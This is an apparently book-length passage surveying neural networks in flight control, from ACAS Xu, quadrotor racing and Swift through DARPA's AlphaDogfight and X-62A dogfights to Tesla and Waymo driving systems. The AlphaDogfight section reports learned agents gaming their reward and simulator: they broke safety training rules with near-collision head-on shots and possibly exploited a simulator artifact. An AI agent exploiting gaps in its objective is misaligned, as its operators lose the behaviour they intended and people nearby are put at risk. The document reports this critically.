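A proposed hybrid would use the network only where a solver has proved that the network's advisories match the table's. Each table entry covers a small region of possible encounters, and the solver checks whether the network gives the same advisory throughout that region. If the solver proves that it does, engineers can delete the entry. They keep the entry if the network disagrees or the solver runs out of time, so an unfinished proof uses memory but does not reduce safety. In flight, a program uses the table wherever an entry remains and the network everywhere else.

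To fit on existing certified hardware alongside the networks, the hybrid could keep less than 5% of the early table, even before counting the index that shows which entries remain. For the larger table in the final standard, the limit is about 2.5%. To stay within these limits, the network would have to agree with the table throughout almost every region, not just at one point in each. The network is unlikely to switch advisories in exactly the same places as the table, so engineers would have to keep many entries along the boundaries between advisories.

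If the proofs succeed, the hybrid gives the same advisory as the table in every situation, so earlier tests of the table still apply. It also repeats any mistakes in the table, including any that cause collisions. But ACAS Xu adds up the scores for several possible positions of the other aircraft, so the network and the table can agree on the best advisory for each position and still make different final choices. The solver would therefore also have to prove that the scores are close enough, and fewer regions are likely to pass that test.

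## Quadrotor flight learned in simulation, from first hover to racing

The ACAS Xu networks chose a turn, which other software carried out, and the camera-guided drones relied on a conventional controller to stay upright. Since 2017, researchers have also trained networks to do this lower-level control, in some cases including setting the speed of each rotor. They mostly use reinforcement learning in simulation, so how well the real drone flies depends on how closely the simulator matches it.

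### Four rotors and what a network can command

Each of a quadrotor's four rotors pushes air downwards, and its thrust grows roughly with the square of its speed. A spinning rotor also twists the drone's body the opposite way, so two rotors turn clockwise and two anticlockwise to cancel the twist. Speeding up all four rotors lifts the drone. Speeding up the two on the left and slowing the two on the right rolls it to the right, and pitch works the same way with the front and rear rotors. To turn on the spot, the drone speeds up the two rotors that spin one way and slows the other two. No rotor pushes sideways, so the drone has to tilt before it can move horizontally.

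A small change in rotor speed is enough to tilt a quadrotor. Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, measured a 40-gram research drone whose rotors sit about 3.5 centimetres to either side of its centre. In hover, each rotor produces about 0.098 newtons of thrust. Speeding up the left rotors by about 2.5% and slowing the right ones by the same amount would make the left rotors push 5% harder and the right ones 5% less. Given its measured inertia, the drone would lean 11 degrees after a tenth of a second.

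A network can output a velocity, which a conventional controller then converts into tilt, rotation rates and motor speeds. It can instead output total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands human racing pilots give with their sticks. A conventional inner loop then only has to make the drone rotate at those rates. If the network outputs the four motor commands directly, there is no conventional loop to correct its errors.

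Direct motor control is harder to learn. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to get a fallen quadrotor off the ground. In 5,000 simulated attempts, a network that commanded thrust and rotation rates succeeded 95% of the time, while one that commanded motor speeds succeeded 69% of the time. The first network probably did better because an inner control loop compensates for disturbances and errors in the model, which a motor-level network has to handle by itself. The drone could reverse its rotors, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary quadrotors.

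But an inner loop can also slow a drone down. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, calculated their drone's fastest possible lap of a figure-eight course. It was 2.24 seconds with an inner loop that accepted rotation rates up to 6 radians per second, and 2.02 seconds, about a tenth less, with direct control of the rotors. To fly the faster lap, the drone would have to rotate at more than 28 radians per second.

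### The first learned flights

In *Autonomous Helicopter Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Andrew Ng and colleagues flew a helicopter with a learned policy. They recorded a human pilot's flight, fitted a model of the helicopter's motion to the recording, and used that model as a simulator to search for a good policy. The policy held the helicopter in a steadier hover than the pilot did, and the group later trained one to hover upside down. Much of the later work on quadrotors also combines real flight data with training in simulation.

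In *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues trained a network to set the thrust of all four rotors. They added the output of a weak conventional attitude controller to the network's, mainly to make training easier. The real drone could recover after someone threw it upside down at 5 metres per second. The network needed only 7 microseconds to calculate each command, but it relied on motion-capture cameras around the room to measure the drone's exact position.

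In *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Attitude Control* (2018), Koch, Mancuso and colleagues used neural networks to replace only the loop that controls a drone's rotation, which a PID controller usually handles. Their best networks beat the PID controller in simulation. That is weak evidence by itself, because the networks were tested in the same simulation they trained in, but Koch's group later ran such a network on a real drone.

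### Where the simulator goes wrong

Motors contribute to the simulation gap because they take time to change speed. Gräfe and colleagues measured a time constant of 50 milliseconds, so a motor completes 63% of a change in that time and 86% in twice that time. In the example above, the drone would lean about 5 degrees after a tenth of a second instead of 11. A network trained with instant motors will get less than half the response it was trained on. As on the F-15, delay combined with strong corrections can cause oscillation.

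On many drones, the electronics do not measure and correct the motor speed, so the same command produces a lower speed as the battery voltage drops. A 5% drop in speed reduces thrust by about 10%. Hard flying lowers the voltage further, because the power a rotor needs grows with the cube of its speed.

Gräfe and colleagues left aerodynamic forces, which are difficult to calculate from first principles, out of their model and still got good results at up to 3 metres per second. The model predicted the real drone's motion well for about 200 milliseconds, after which the predicted and actual motion diverged. Small errors in the position of the centre of gravity had a particularly large effect.

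A simulator can give the policy the drone's exact position, but a real drone has to estimate it. Fast flight blurs the camera image, and the estimate can drift far from the actual position.

### Three ways to narrow the gap

The simplest remedy is to randomise the simulator. Zhao and colleagues varied thrust and inertia by up to 10%, pushed the simulated drone with random forces of up to 10% of its weight, and added noise to its sensors. Sadeghi and Levine had randomised their wall textures for the same reason.

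Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes policies too cautious. They trained one policy with random pushes of up to 0.1 newtons in each direction, about a third of their drone's weight. To hold position against a sideways push that strong, the drone must lean about 18 degrees into it. A policy without information about the push cannot lean the right way in advance, so it learns a compromise for all possible pushes.

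A second remedy is to measure how the real drone differs from the simulator and correct the simulator. This can take only a minute or so of flight, but the corrections are specific to one drone, and sometimes to one track.

The third remedy is adaptation in flight. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Neural-Fly*, where a network helps a drone fly in strong wind. They wrote the unmodelled aerodynamic force as

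force = φ(x) · a

Here φ(x) is the output of a network that receives the drone's state, and a is a short list of coefficients. The network is trained before flight on 12 minutes of recordings in different winds, and only a changes during flight. The network captures what all winds have in common, and the coefficients capture the current wind. In a wind tunnel, at wind speeds of up to 12.1 metres per second, the drone followed its path much more accurately than with conventional adaptive controllers. Engineers had chosen the inputs to the F-15's adaptive weights by hand, whereas *Neural-Fly* learned its inputs from data.

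Saj and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation that received the true disturbance as an input, expressed as three forces and three torques. They then trained a second network to estimate those six numbers from the drone's recent motion and motor signals. On the real drone, the estimate was off by a roughly constant amount even without any disturbance. Three short flights were enough to measure this offset and subtract it.

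### Swift: finding the gates

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that combined reinforcement learning with corrections from real flights. Swift raced against three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven square gates. Human pilots race by watching live video from the drone, and Swift also had to rely on its own sensors.

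One program estimated Swift's motion from camera images and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. Small errors in such an estimate add up, causing it to drift. To correct the drift, a convolutional network found the corners of the gates in each image, and another program used a map of the gates to calculate the drone's position from where the corners appeared.

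This calculation is also imperfect, so a Kalman filter combined the two sources according to their uncertainty. In one dimension, the update is

new drift estimate = old estimate + K × (measured drift − old estimate)

with K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the old estimate and R that of the measurement. Suppose the filter estimates a drift of 0.3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a gate suggests 0.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then K = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and the new estimate is 0.46 metres. To find R, the program moved the detected corners slightly in 20 different ways and checked how much the calculated position changed.

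### Swift: the policy and its reward

The control network received 31 numbers:

- 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation
- 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone
- 4 for its own previous command

The control network had two hidden layers of 128 units and output the total thrust and three rotation rates. It had 20,864 weights, just over half as many as ALVINN's first network had in 1988. It could be this small because it never received an image.

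The reward at each step added up four parts. The main one was progress towards the next gate:

progress reward = λ × (previous distance to gate − current distance)

Over a whole approach, this adds up to λ times the starting distance, so a detour earns nothing extra. A faster drone earns more because it reaches more gates before the simulated flight ends. The second part rewarded pointing the camera at the next gate, because seeing it improves the position estimate. The third encouraged smooth commands, and the fourth was a penalty of 5 for hitting a gate or leaving the permitted area, either of which also ended the flight.

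Training used 100 simulated drones and 100 million steps, and took 50 minutes on one workstation. Kaufmann and colleagues then flew the policy on the real track for about 50 seconds in total, with motion capture supplying its position. They compared the onboard estimates and the simulator's predictions with what the drone had done.

The researchers handled the two kinds of error differently. The drone's unexplained accelerations were largely repeatable, so for each simulated moment a program averaged the accelerations from the five most similar moments in the recordings. The position errors varied from flight to flight, so the researchers used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can generate many different plausible drifts. Swift then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. Repeating the procedure changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

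The data came from the same track as the races, so the result is limited evidence about flying elsewhere. The human pilots also had a week to practise on the track.

### Swift's 25 races

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Opponent's best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |

Swift's best time for the three laps was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than Vanover's. Swift won 15 of the 25 races. If the races were independent, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 79%, so the results show that Swift raced at the champions' level but not that it was reliably better.

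Kaufmann and colleagues attribute four of Swift's ten losses to collisions with the opponent, four to collisions with a gate, and only two to being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent. It always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas a human with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

Swift took off 120 milliseconds earlier than the pilots on average and made tighter turns. Part of this advantage came from faster reactions, since Swift needed about 40 milliseconds to respond and expert pilots about 220. At an average speed of roughly 13 metres per second, a drone covers about half a metre in 40 milliseconds and almost 3 metres in 220. Swift could also measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. The pilots had faster cameras, which delivered 120 images per second compared with Swift's 30.

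Swift's perception worked only if the track looked much as it had during training. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make the system fail, while human pilots handle such changes well. They suggest training the gate detector and the model of position errors under more varied conditions. Human pilots could also keep flying after a crash at full speed if the drone still worked, but Swift had not learned to do this.

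### Why the learned policy beat optimal control

The established alternative is optimal control. In racing, this usually means that a program uses a model of the drone to calculate the fastest path through the gates, and a controller keeps the drone on that path. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested this approach in a simulator with exact positions and a perfect model, it flew the fastest lap of all the methods, but with either realistic aerodynamics or realistic position errors, it could not complete a lap.

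However, two policies trained by reinforcement learning without real flight data failed in the same way, even though one had trained in a randomised simulator. Swift's success therefore depended heavily on the real data as well as on reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair. They repeated part of it with the same model of position errors for every method. The other methods then completed more of the track, but only Swift's finished it reliably.

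Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from a better objective, not from better optimisation. Suppose a gust pushes a drone 40 centimetres to the left of its planned path just before a wide gate. A path-following controller steers it back because its objective is to stay near the path, even though that path was the fastest only for a drone exactly on it. A policy rewarded for progress can fly through the left half of the gate and continue.

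Control engineers have answered this in two ways. One was to improve the objective. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) had an optimal controller maximise progress while keeping the drone inside a corridor through the gates, and they corrected its model with real flight data. The controller's lap times were similar to those of the best learned policy, and it hit no gates in their tests. This supports Song and colleagues' explanation, but it also means the better objective does not require a neural network policy.

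In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) argued that such comparisons often favour the learned controller by giving it the exact objective, more data for tuning and more information about the path ahead. When they gave both controllers the same advantages in a path-following task, the difference in performance shrank considerably. The conventional controller was more accurate once it had settled, while the learned one did better in agile manoeuvres. Racing consists almost entirely of such manoeuvres, so it is probably among the best cases for reinforcement learning.

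### Abu Dhabi, 2025

In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League held a competition with a prize pool of $1 million. According to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), a paper by one of the teams, each drone had a single forward-facing camera and an IMU. The drones flew through gates 1.5 metres square in an area of 95 by 28 metres. The events were a two-lap time trial, a straight-line drag race, a race between four autonomous drones, and a duel against human pilots.

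A2RL's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race* lists MAVLab, a team from Delft University of Technology, as the winner of every event except the four-drone race, which went to TII Racing from Abu Dhabi. MAVLab describes its system in *MonoRace* (2026). A convolutional network finds the gates, and a program combines these detections with the IMU's measurements to estimate the drone's position and motion. A small control network then sends commands directly to the motors. ESA (2025) traces the work behind this controller to the Advanced Concepts Team, a research group at the European Space Agency.

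Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the drone flew two laps of 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, reached 102 kilometres per hour, and beat the times of three former world champions. The network sent 500 motor commands per second, so even at top speed the drone moved less than 6 centimetres between commands. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, told Live Science that the training simulator drew no images, because the control network only receives an estimate of the drone's state. *MonoRace* reports that in the race the system had to cope with interference in the camera image and with accelerations beyond the range of its IMU.

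This was a harder test than Swift's in some ways, because the organisers chose the course and the drone had one camera. It also showed that direct motor control can work at racing speed. But the performance was far from typical of the field. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* reports its system's top speeds as 43.2 kilometres per hour in one event and just over 59 in another.

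### Abu Dhabi, 2026

A human pilot won the duel the next year. A2RL (2026) reports that TII Racing had the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, ahead of MAVLab's 12.832. TII's drone then faced Minchan Kim, a South Korean champion, in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*).

After eight races the score was 4–4. In the ninth and last, the autonomous drone hit a gate and could not recover, according to an Arabic report by Khaleej Times, *With Human Intelligence and Determination, Minchan Kim Defeats Self-Driving Drones in Abu Dhabi*, and Kim won 5–4. He had often let the drone take the lead in the early races and flown more carefully himself. The result shows that speed alone was not enough to win, though the narrow margin does not show that Kim was the better racer.

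Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher at TII, told Khaleej Times that Kim had also crashed but could recover, while her team's drone could not. She said unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera, and turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb the sensors until the drone loses control. Kaufmann and colleagues had reported the same weaknesses in crash recovery and lighting in Swift three years earlier.

A race between four autonomous drones went worse, and only one finished. Two hit gates almost immediately and a third spiralled off course. A time trial on an empty track doesn't test how drones affect each other. A policy trained alone in simulation also gets no training in another drone's turbulence unless its designers simulate it.

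### Getting up after a fall

A crashed quadrotor may lie upside down, with its rotors pushing it into the ground, so Zhao and colleagues used rotors that can spin in reverse. Hwangbo's thrown drone had free space around it and exact position measurements, but theirs started on the ground with only an IMU and a downward-facing sensor for distance and apparent motion. That sensor is useless while the drone is upside down, so the network has a memory and uses earlier measurements to estimate the missing information.

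Reinforcement learning here trains two networks, the policy and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. Only the policy has to run on the real drone, so the critic can receive the exact simulated state. When the critic had this state, the policy succeeded 95% of the time in simulation, compared with 7% when the critic had only the drone's sensor data.

The researchers tested the policy on the real drone without further training, starting half the attempts upright and half upside down. Their inner loop measures how strongly the drone is rotating in response to its motors and corrects for any difference. They compared it with a simpler proportional controller.

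| Condition | Recoveries with the correcting inner loop | Recoveries with the simpler one |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wind | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Extra weight | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Successful recoveries took about 1.3 seconds. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, and the difference in wind is too small to mean much. The drone also recovered outdoors on several surfaces, including a slope, which had not been part of its training. Its motion sensor works badly in poor light or over plain surfaces, so lighting is a problem here too. The policy only brings the drone back to a hover, so to rejoin a race the drone would also have to work out where it is on the track.

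### Practising on the real drone

Ren and colleagues let a drone improve its flying in midair. It started with a slow policy trained on a simple model. A small network then learned the difference between the model's predictions and the drone's measured motion, and the policy was improved in simulation using the corrected model. Each simulated flight started from the drone's latest measured state and was kept short because the model's errors add up over time. One round of learning took about nine seconds, while the drone kept flying.

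The system also adjusted the speed of the task. The planned path gives a position for each moment, and a factor α stretches or compresses its timing. Halving α doubles every speed and quadruples every acceleration. The system chose α by minimising

J = λ_speed × α + λ_safe × Σ Ψ(error − limit)

where Ψ is close to zero while the predicted distance from the path is well below the limit and rises steadily above it. As long as the drone follows the path accurately, the first term makes it fly faster. When the error gets too large, the second term slows it down.

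In about 100 seconds of flight, the drone's top speed on a back-and-forth course rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. Flying the same path at the higher speed takes about 13 times the acceleration. The researchers also clipped the propellers and added a 60-gram weight to the 192-gram drone. The drone's tracking error fell sharply after one round of learning, and it settled at a lower top speed suited to its new condition.

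Ren and colleagues' drone can respond to a large error by slowing down, which the F-15's network could not do. But its learning rule, like the F-15's, includes no measure of how close the control loop is to oscillating. The experiments relied on motion capture for accurate positions and on a powerful graphics processor on the ground for learning. With only onboard sensors, the drone would have to learn from position estimates that get worse as it flies faster.

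## Neural networks flying fighter jets, since 2020

In a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, the target manoeuvres and attacks, unlike the fixed gates in a drone race. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), begun in 2019, aims to have software do the dogfighting while the pilot directs several aircraft at once. In August 2020, at the end of its opening contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, a neural network beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. In 2023, software trained by machine learning flew a real fighter jet against one flown by a human pilot.

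### A simulator with perfect information

Eight teams took part, from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Each team built an agent, a program that chooses the aircraft's actions. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator around an open-source model of how aircraft fly (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022).

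Pope, Ide and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second. Their paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), explains that the agents' commands replaced the pilot's stick, pedal and throttle inputs to the F-16's simulated flight control system. The simulator gave each agent the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft without sensor noise, whereas a real pilot has to find the opponent first and then estimate what it is doing.

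The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at most 1 degree to any side, and between 500 and 3,000 feet away:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

The rate is 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. The cone is only about 35 feet wide at 1,000 feet, so precise aiming is important. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or descended below an altitude of 1,000 feet. The fight was a draw if neither had lost after 300 seconds.

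### Falco's training and its five wins

Heron Systems, a small company, built the winning agent, Falco. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that Falco learned by reinforcement learning from at least 4 billion training examples over about five weeks. It trained against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Training against a league makes an agent less likely to learn tricks that work on only one opponent.

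In earlier rounds, Heron's agents had flown below the minimum altitude in almost half of the situations where they were defending, so the company concentrated on fixing this. Falco also changed its commands only about ten times a second, while many competitors seemed to change theirs 50 times. Benjamin Bell, its lead developer, believes the smoother control helped it keep an opponent inside the cone.

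Falco beat Lockheed's agent 16–4 in the final and then faced a pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and did not feel the forces of hard turns. He also adapted during the match, while the rules did not allow Falco to learn. In the fifth fight he flew down towards the minimum altitude and survived longer, but still lost.

An agent that wins five fights out of five could have a true win rate as low as about 48%, even if the fights were independent. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course 5–0. But in Pope and colleagues' own tests, it lost 57 of 300 fights against three earlier agents, though it began some of those fights at a disadvantage. Its perfect score against one pilot was therefore a poor predictor of its results against other opponents.

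### Why the agents attacked head-on

Falco usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Air Force training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid them to shoot from an angle above 135 degrees, where 180 degrees is nose to nose. The simulator did not enforce these rules, and Daniel Javorsek, who managed the contest for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft broke them routinely.

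The damage formula depends on distance and aim but not on which way the opponent faces, so a head-on shot counts as much as a shot from behind. Head-on shots are hard to aim because two aircraft closing at 1,200 feet per second go from 3,000 to 500 feet apart in about two seconds. Exact measurements of the opponent's motion make aiming much easier.

Lockheed's agent shows how a reward can encourage or discourage this tactic. It consisted of three neural networks with different rewards and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. The first learned to get behind the opponent. Part of its reward was

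(θ − 2) × S − θ + 1

Here θ is how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent, from 0 (straight at it) to 1 (directly away). S is close to 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and close to 1 when the agent is in front. Aiming at the opponent from behind therefore earns +1, and aiming at it head-on earns −1.

The other two networks, called shooters, had −θ^(4/9) instead of this formula. It gives zero, the highest possible value, for perfect aim from any direction. The exponent also makes the last few degrees count for more. Turning from 18 degrees off target to exactly on target gains 0.36, compared with 0.10 if the penalty were −θ. The shooters lost points for being in the opponent's sights, but Pope and colleagues report that the networks still learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The researchers attribute this to the missing penalty for position, although the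 shooters also trained from different starting positions.

Reinforcement learning produced behaviour that scored well under the formulas it was given, but this behaviour may not be good flying if the formulas or the simulator leave out something important. The training rules protect pilots during practice and would not apply in a real fight, and Banger said he would gladly let an autonomous aircraft take such shots at an enemy. But the tactic relied on perfect information and a gun that never missed. According to The Next Web (2020), Javorsek warned that the agents might also have been exploiting a "weird digital artifact" in the simulator.

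An untrained agent almost never hits anything, so rewarding damage alone would give it very little to learn from. Developers therefore add other rewards, such as one for aiming. DeMay and colleagues warn that these extra rewards often encourage unintended behaviour. They recommend starting with easier tasks and gradually making them harder, which can remove the need for extra rewards.

Pope and colleagues also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were about one part in a million, but because the agent acted 50 times a second, they grew and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two.

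### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA had planned to test the agents on small drones next but went straight to the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Agents send commands to the X-62A's computer as if they were controlling a simulated aircraft. In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI, which had bought Heron, each flew agents on it against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, a sign of the simulation gap.

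Announcements about these and later flights rarely specify what kind of program was flying:

| Flights | Opponent | Official description of the agent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Machine learning | No major problems |
| X-62A, September 2023 | F-16 with a human pilot | Machine learning | No broken training rules; no win rate |
| X-62A, April 2026 | T-38 jet | AI | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
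| Converted F-16s, 2026 | Not given | AI | An agent controlled the aircraft |

The agents of 2022 and 2023 were probably neural networks. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE at the time, said that the AI had taught itself to dogfight in billions of simulated runs, which describes reinforcement learning of the kind used in AlphaDogfight. The 2026 flights are described as using "AI", which may or may not mean a neural network.

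### Putting the rules into training

Hefron also said that the earlier simulations had not stopped agents from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that developers added these limits shortly before the real flights, and that an agent could fly the X-62A only once it had shown it routinely flew safely. According to a Defense Department summary quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team trained and tested the agents on requirements to stay within safe speeds and manoeuvres, avoid the ground and other aircraft, follow the combat training rules, and fire only with a clear line to the target.

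The summary lists these rules but not their reward formulas. A penalty in the reward does not guarantee that an agent will obey the rule. Suppose a head-on pass adds 10 points and coming within 500 feet subtracts 20. If 40% of passes come that close, each pass still gains 2 points on average, so the agent will keep making them. With a penalty of 100, the passes would lose points on average, but a very large penalty can also teach an agent to avoid the opponent altogether.

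The X-62A's software also included "safety trips", which The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes as code to keep the aircraft within permitted limits and prevent collisions. An official in an ACE video said that the agents never broke the training rules during the test campaign, a clear change from AlphaDogfight. Officials did not report how often the safety trips intervened, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to them and how much to training.

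### Dogfights with a safety pilot on board

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in just over a second.

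Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch off the agent at any time. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights, which made up only part of the programme's 21 test flights. A pilot can barely recognise a mistake and react to it within about a second, so the planned distance between the aircraft was also an important protection.

The dogfights were also easier than combat in some ways. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The task, inputs and outputs were fixed during development, so the flights do not show how the agents would handle a different task.

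### Win rates that nobody has published

Breaking Defense reports that officials declined to give the agents' win rate, citing national security. Hefron told reporters that the tests were meant to show that such agents could be flown safely, and that asking who won left out much of what the team had tested (Defense One, 2024).

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall made a stronger claim in December 2023, saying that in DARPA's work pitting crewed fighters against uncrewed ones, "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say how many fights there had been or whether they were real or simulated. He attributed the result mainly to speed, claiming that the AI acts in a microsecond while the best pilots need a few tenths of a second. A fast calculation does not make the aircraft respond that quickly, though, and Falco won with about ten commands per second.

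Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of engagements. Shield AI would need thousands of fights to support that figure, so it almost certainly comes from simulation. Without knowing the opponents and starting positions, readers can infer little from it about a real fight.

### A different agent almost every day

Engineers retrained the agents daily, updated the aircraft overnight and flew the new version the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. They changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights. These daily updates let them correct problems quickly, which is a strong reason to have a test aircraft that accepts new agents so easily.

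It also makes the flights weak evidence about reliability. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 without a takeover, its true takeover rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight (at 95% confidence). Since the agents kept changing, each version flew far fewer than 21 times. The last version was probably the best, but a change that fixes one fault can introduce another, and only more flights with the same version would reveal it.

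Air Force Secretary Kendall rode in the X-62A's front seat in May 2024 while an agent flew it in pursuit of another jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The ride showed the Air Force's confidence in the system, but a single flight provides almost no statistical evidence of its reliability.

### Intercepts with a real sensor, April 2026

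The X-62A began using a real sensor to track its target in tests called HAVE HEAT. An infrared pod under the aircraft followed the heat of a T-38 jet and passed target data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept. Lockheed Martin (2026), which made both the pod and the agent, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms that agents intercepted an airborne target using live infrared data but does not give these numbers.

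This was an advance on the earlier dogfights, because sensor data is noisy and incomplete. Lockheed does not report how many intercepts the team attempted. If all 27 attempts succeeded, the true success rate would probably be above 87% under the same conditions. If 27 of 40 attempts succeeded, the observed rate would be only 68%. An intercept is also easier than a dogfight, since the agent only has to reach a good position and does not have to outmanoeuvre an attacking opponent.

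In a parallel series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, the Air Force put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested stricter safety rules to keep agents within limits the user set. Kohler does not report how often those rules intervened.

### Ordinary F-16s with a switch

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so the Air Force and DARPA have also converted standard F-16s under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). DARPA (2026) announced in July that one of these F-16s was flying under the control of an AI agent. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. Pilots stay in the cockpit to monitor the agent. The announcement does not include the number of flights, takeovers or failures.

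DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents at once in fights beyond visual range, where pilots are too far apart to see each other. The agents will then have to act on incomplete information from sensors, which agents in AlphaDogfight never had to do. James Valpiani, who managed the work for DARPA, said that many hard questions remain about how well such agents perform and how far people can trust them. A group of similar aircraft would make it practical to fly one unchanged agent many times and count its failures.

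## End-to-end networks in cars on public roads, since 2023

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, can steer, brake, change lanes and turn at junctions. Ordinary car owners have to watch the road and take over when necessary, a job similar to that of the trained safety pilots who watched the agent in the X-62A for mistakes. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for approval in Europe, gives the distance driven with FSD as more than 6.5 billion miles. Waymo's taxis have driven about 200 million miles, but with nobody at the wheel.

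### What "end-to-end" means now

NVIDIA's 2016 network turned a camera image directly into a steering command. Newer end-to-end networks usually plan a path for the next few seconds, and many also produce intermediate outputs, such as the positions of other vehicles and a map of the lanes. They still count as end-to-end if all the parts are trained together, with backpropagation from the planned path to the layers that process the images.

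Suppose a detection network misses a parked car behind the vehicle and a cyclist in front of it. If the network is trained separately, its score counts both misses the same. Joint training with the planner mainly corrects the missed cyclist, because only that mistake spoils the planned path.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system trained in this way. One part combines camera, laser and radar data so that the car can react quickly. A second, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can suggest turning around when a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane. A third predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The system also outputs objects and lanes in a form that other programs can read, and a separate program on the car uses such information to check each path.

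According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the checking program compares paths with physical limits and traffic laws. The program is itself partly learned, so it could make learned mistakes of its own. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the size of the networks or how often the program rejects a path.

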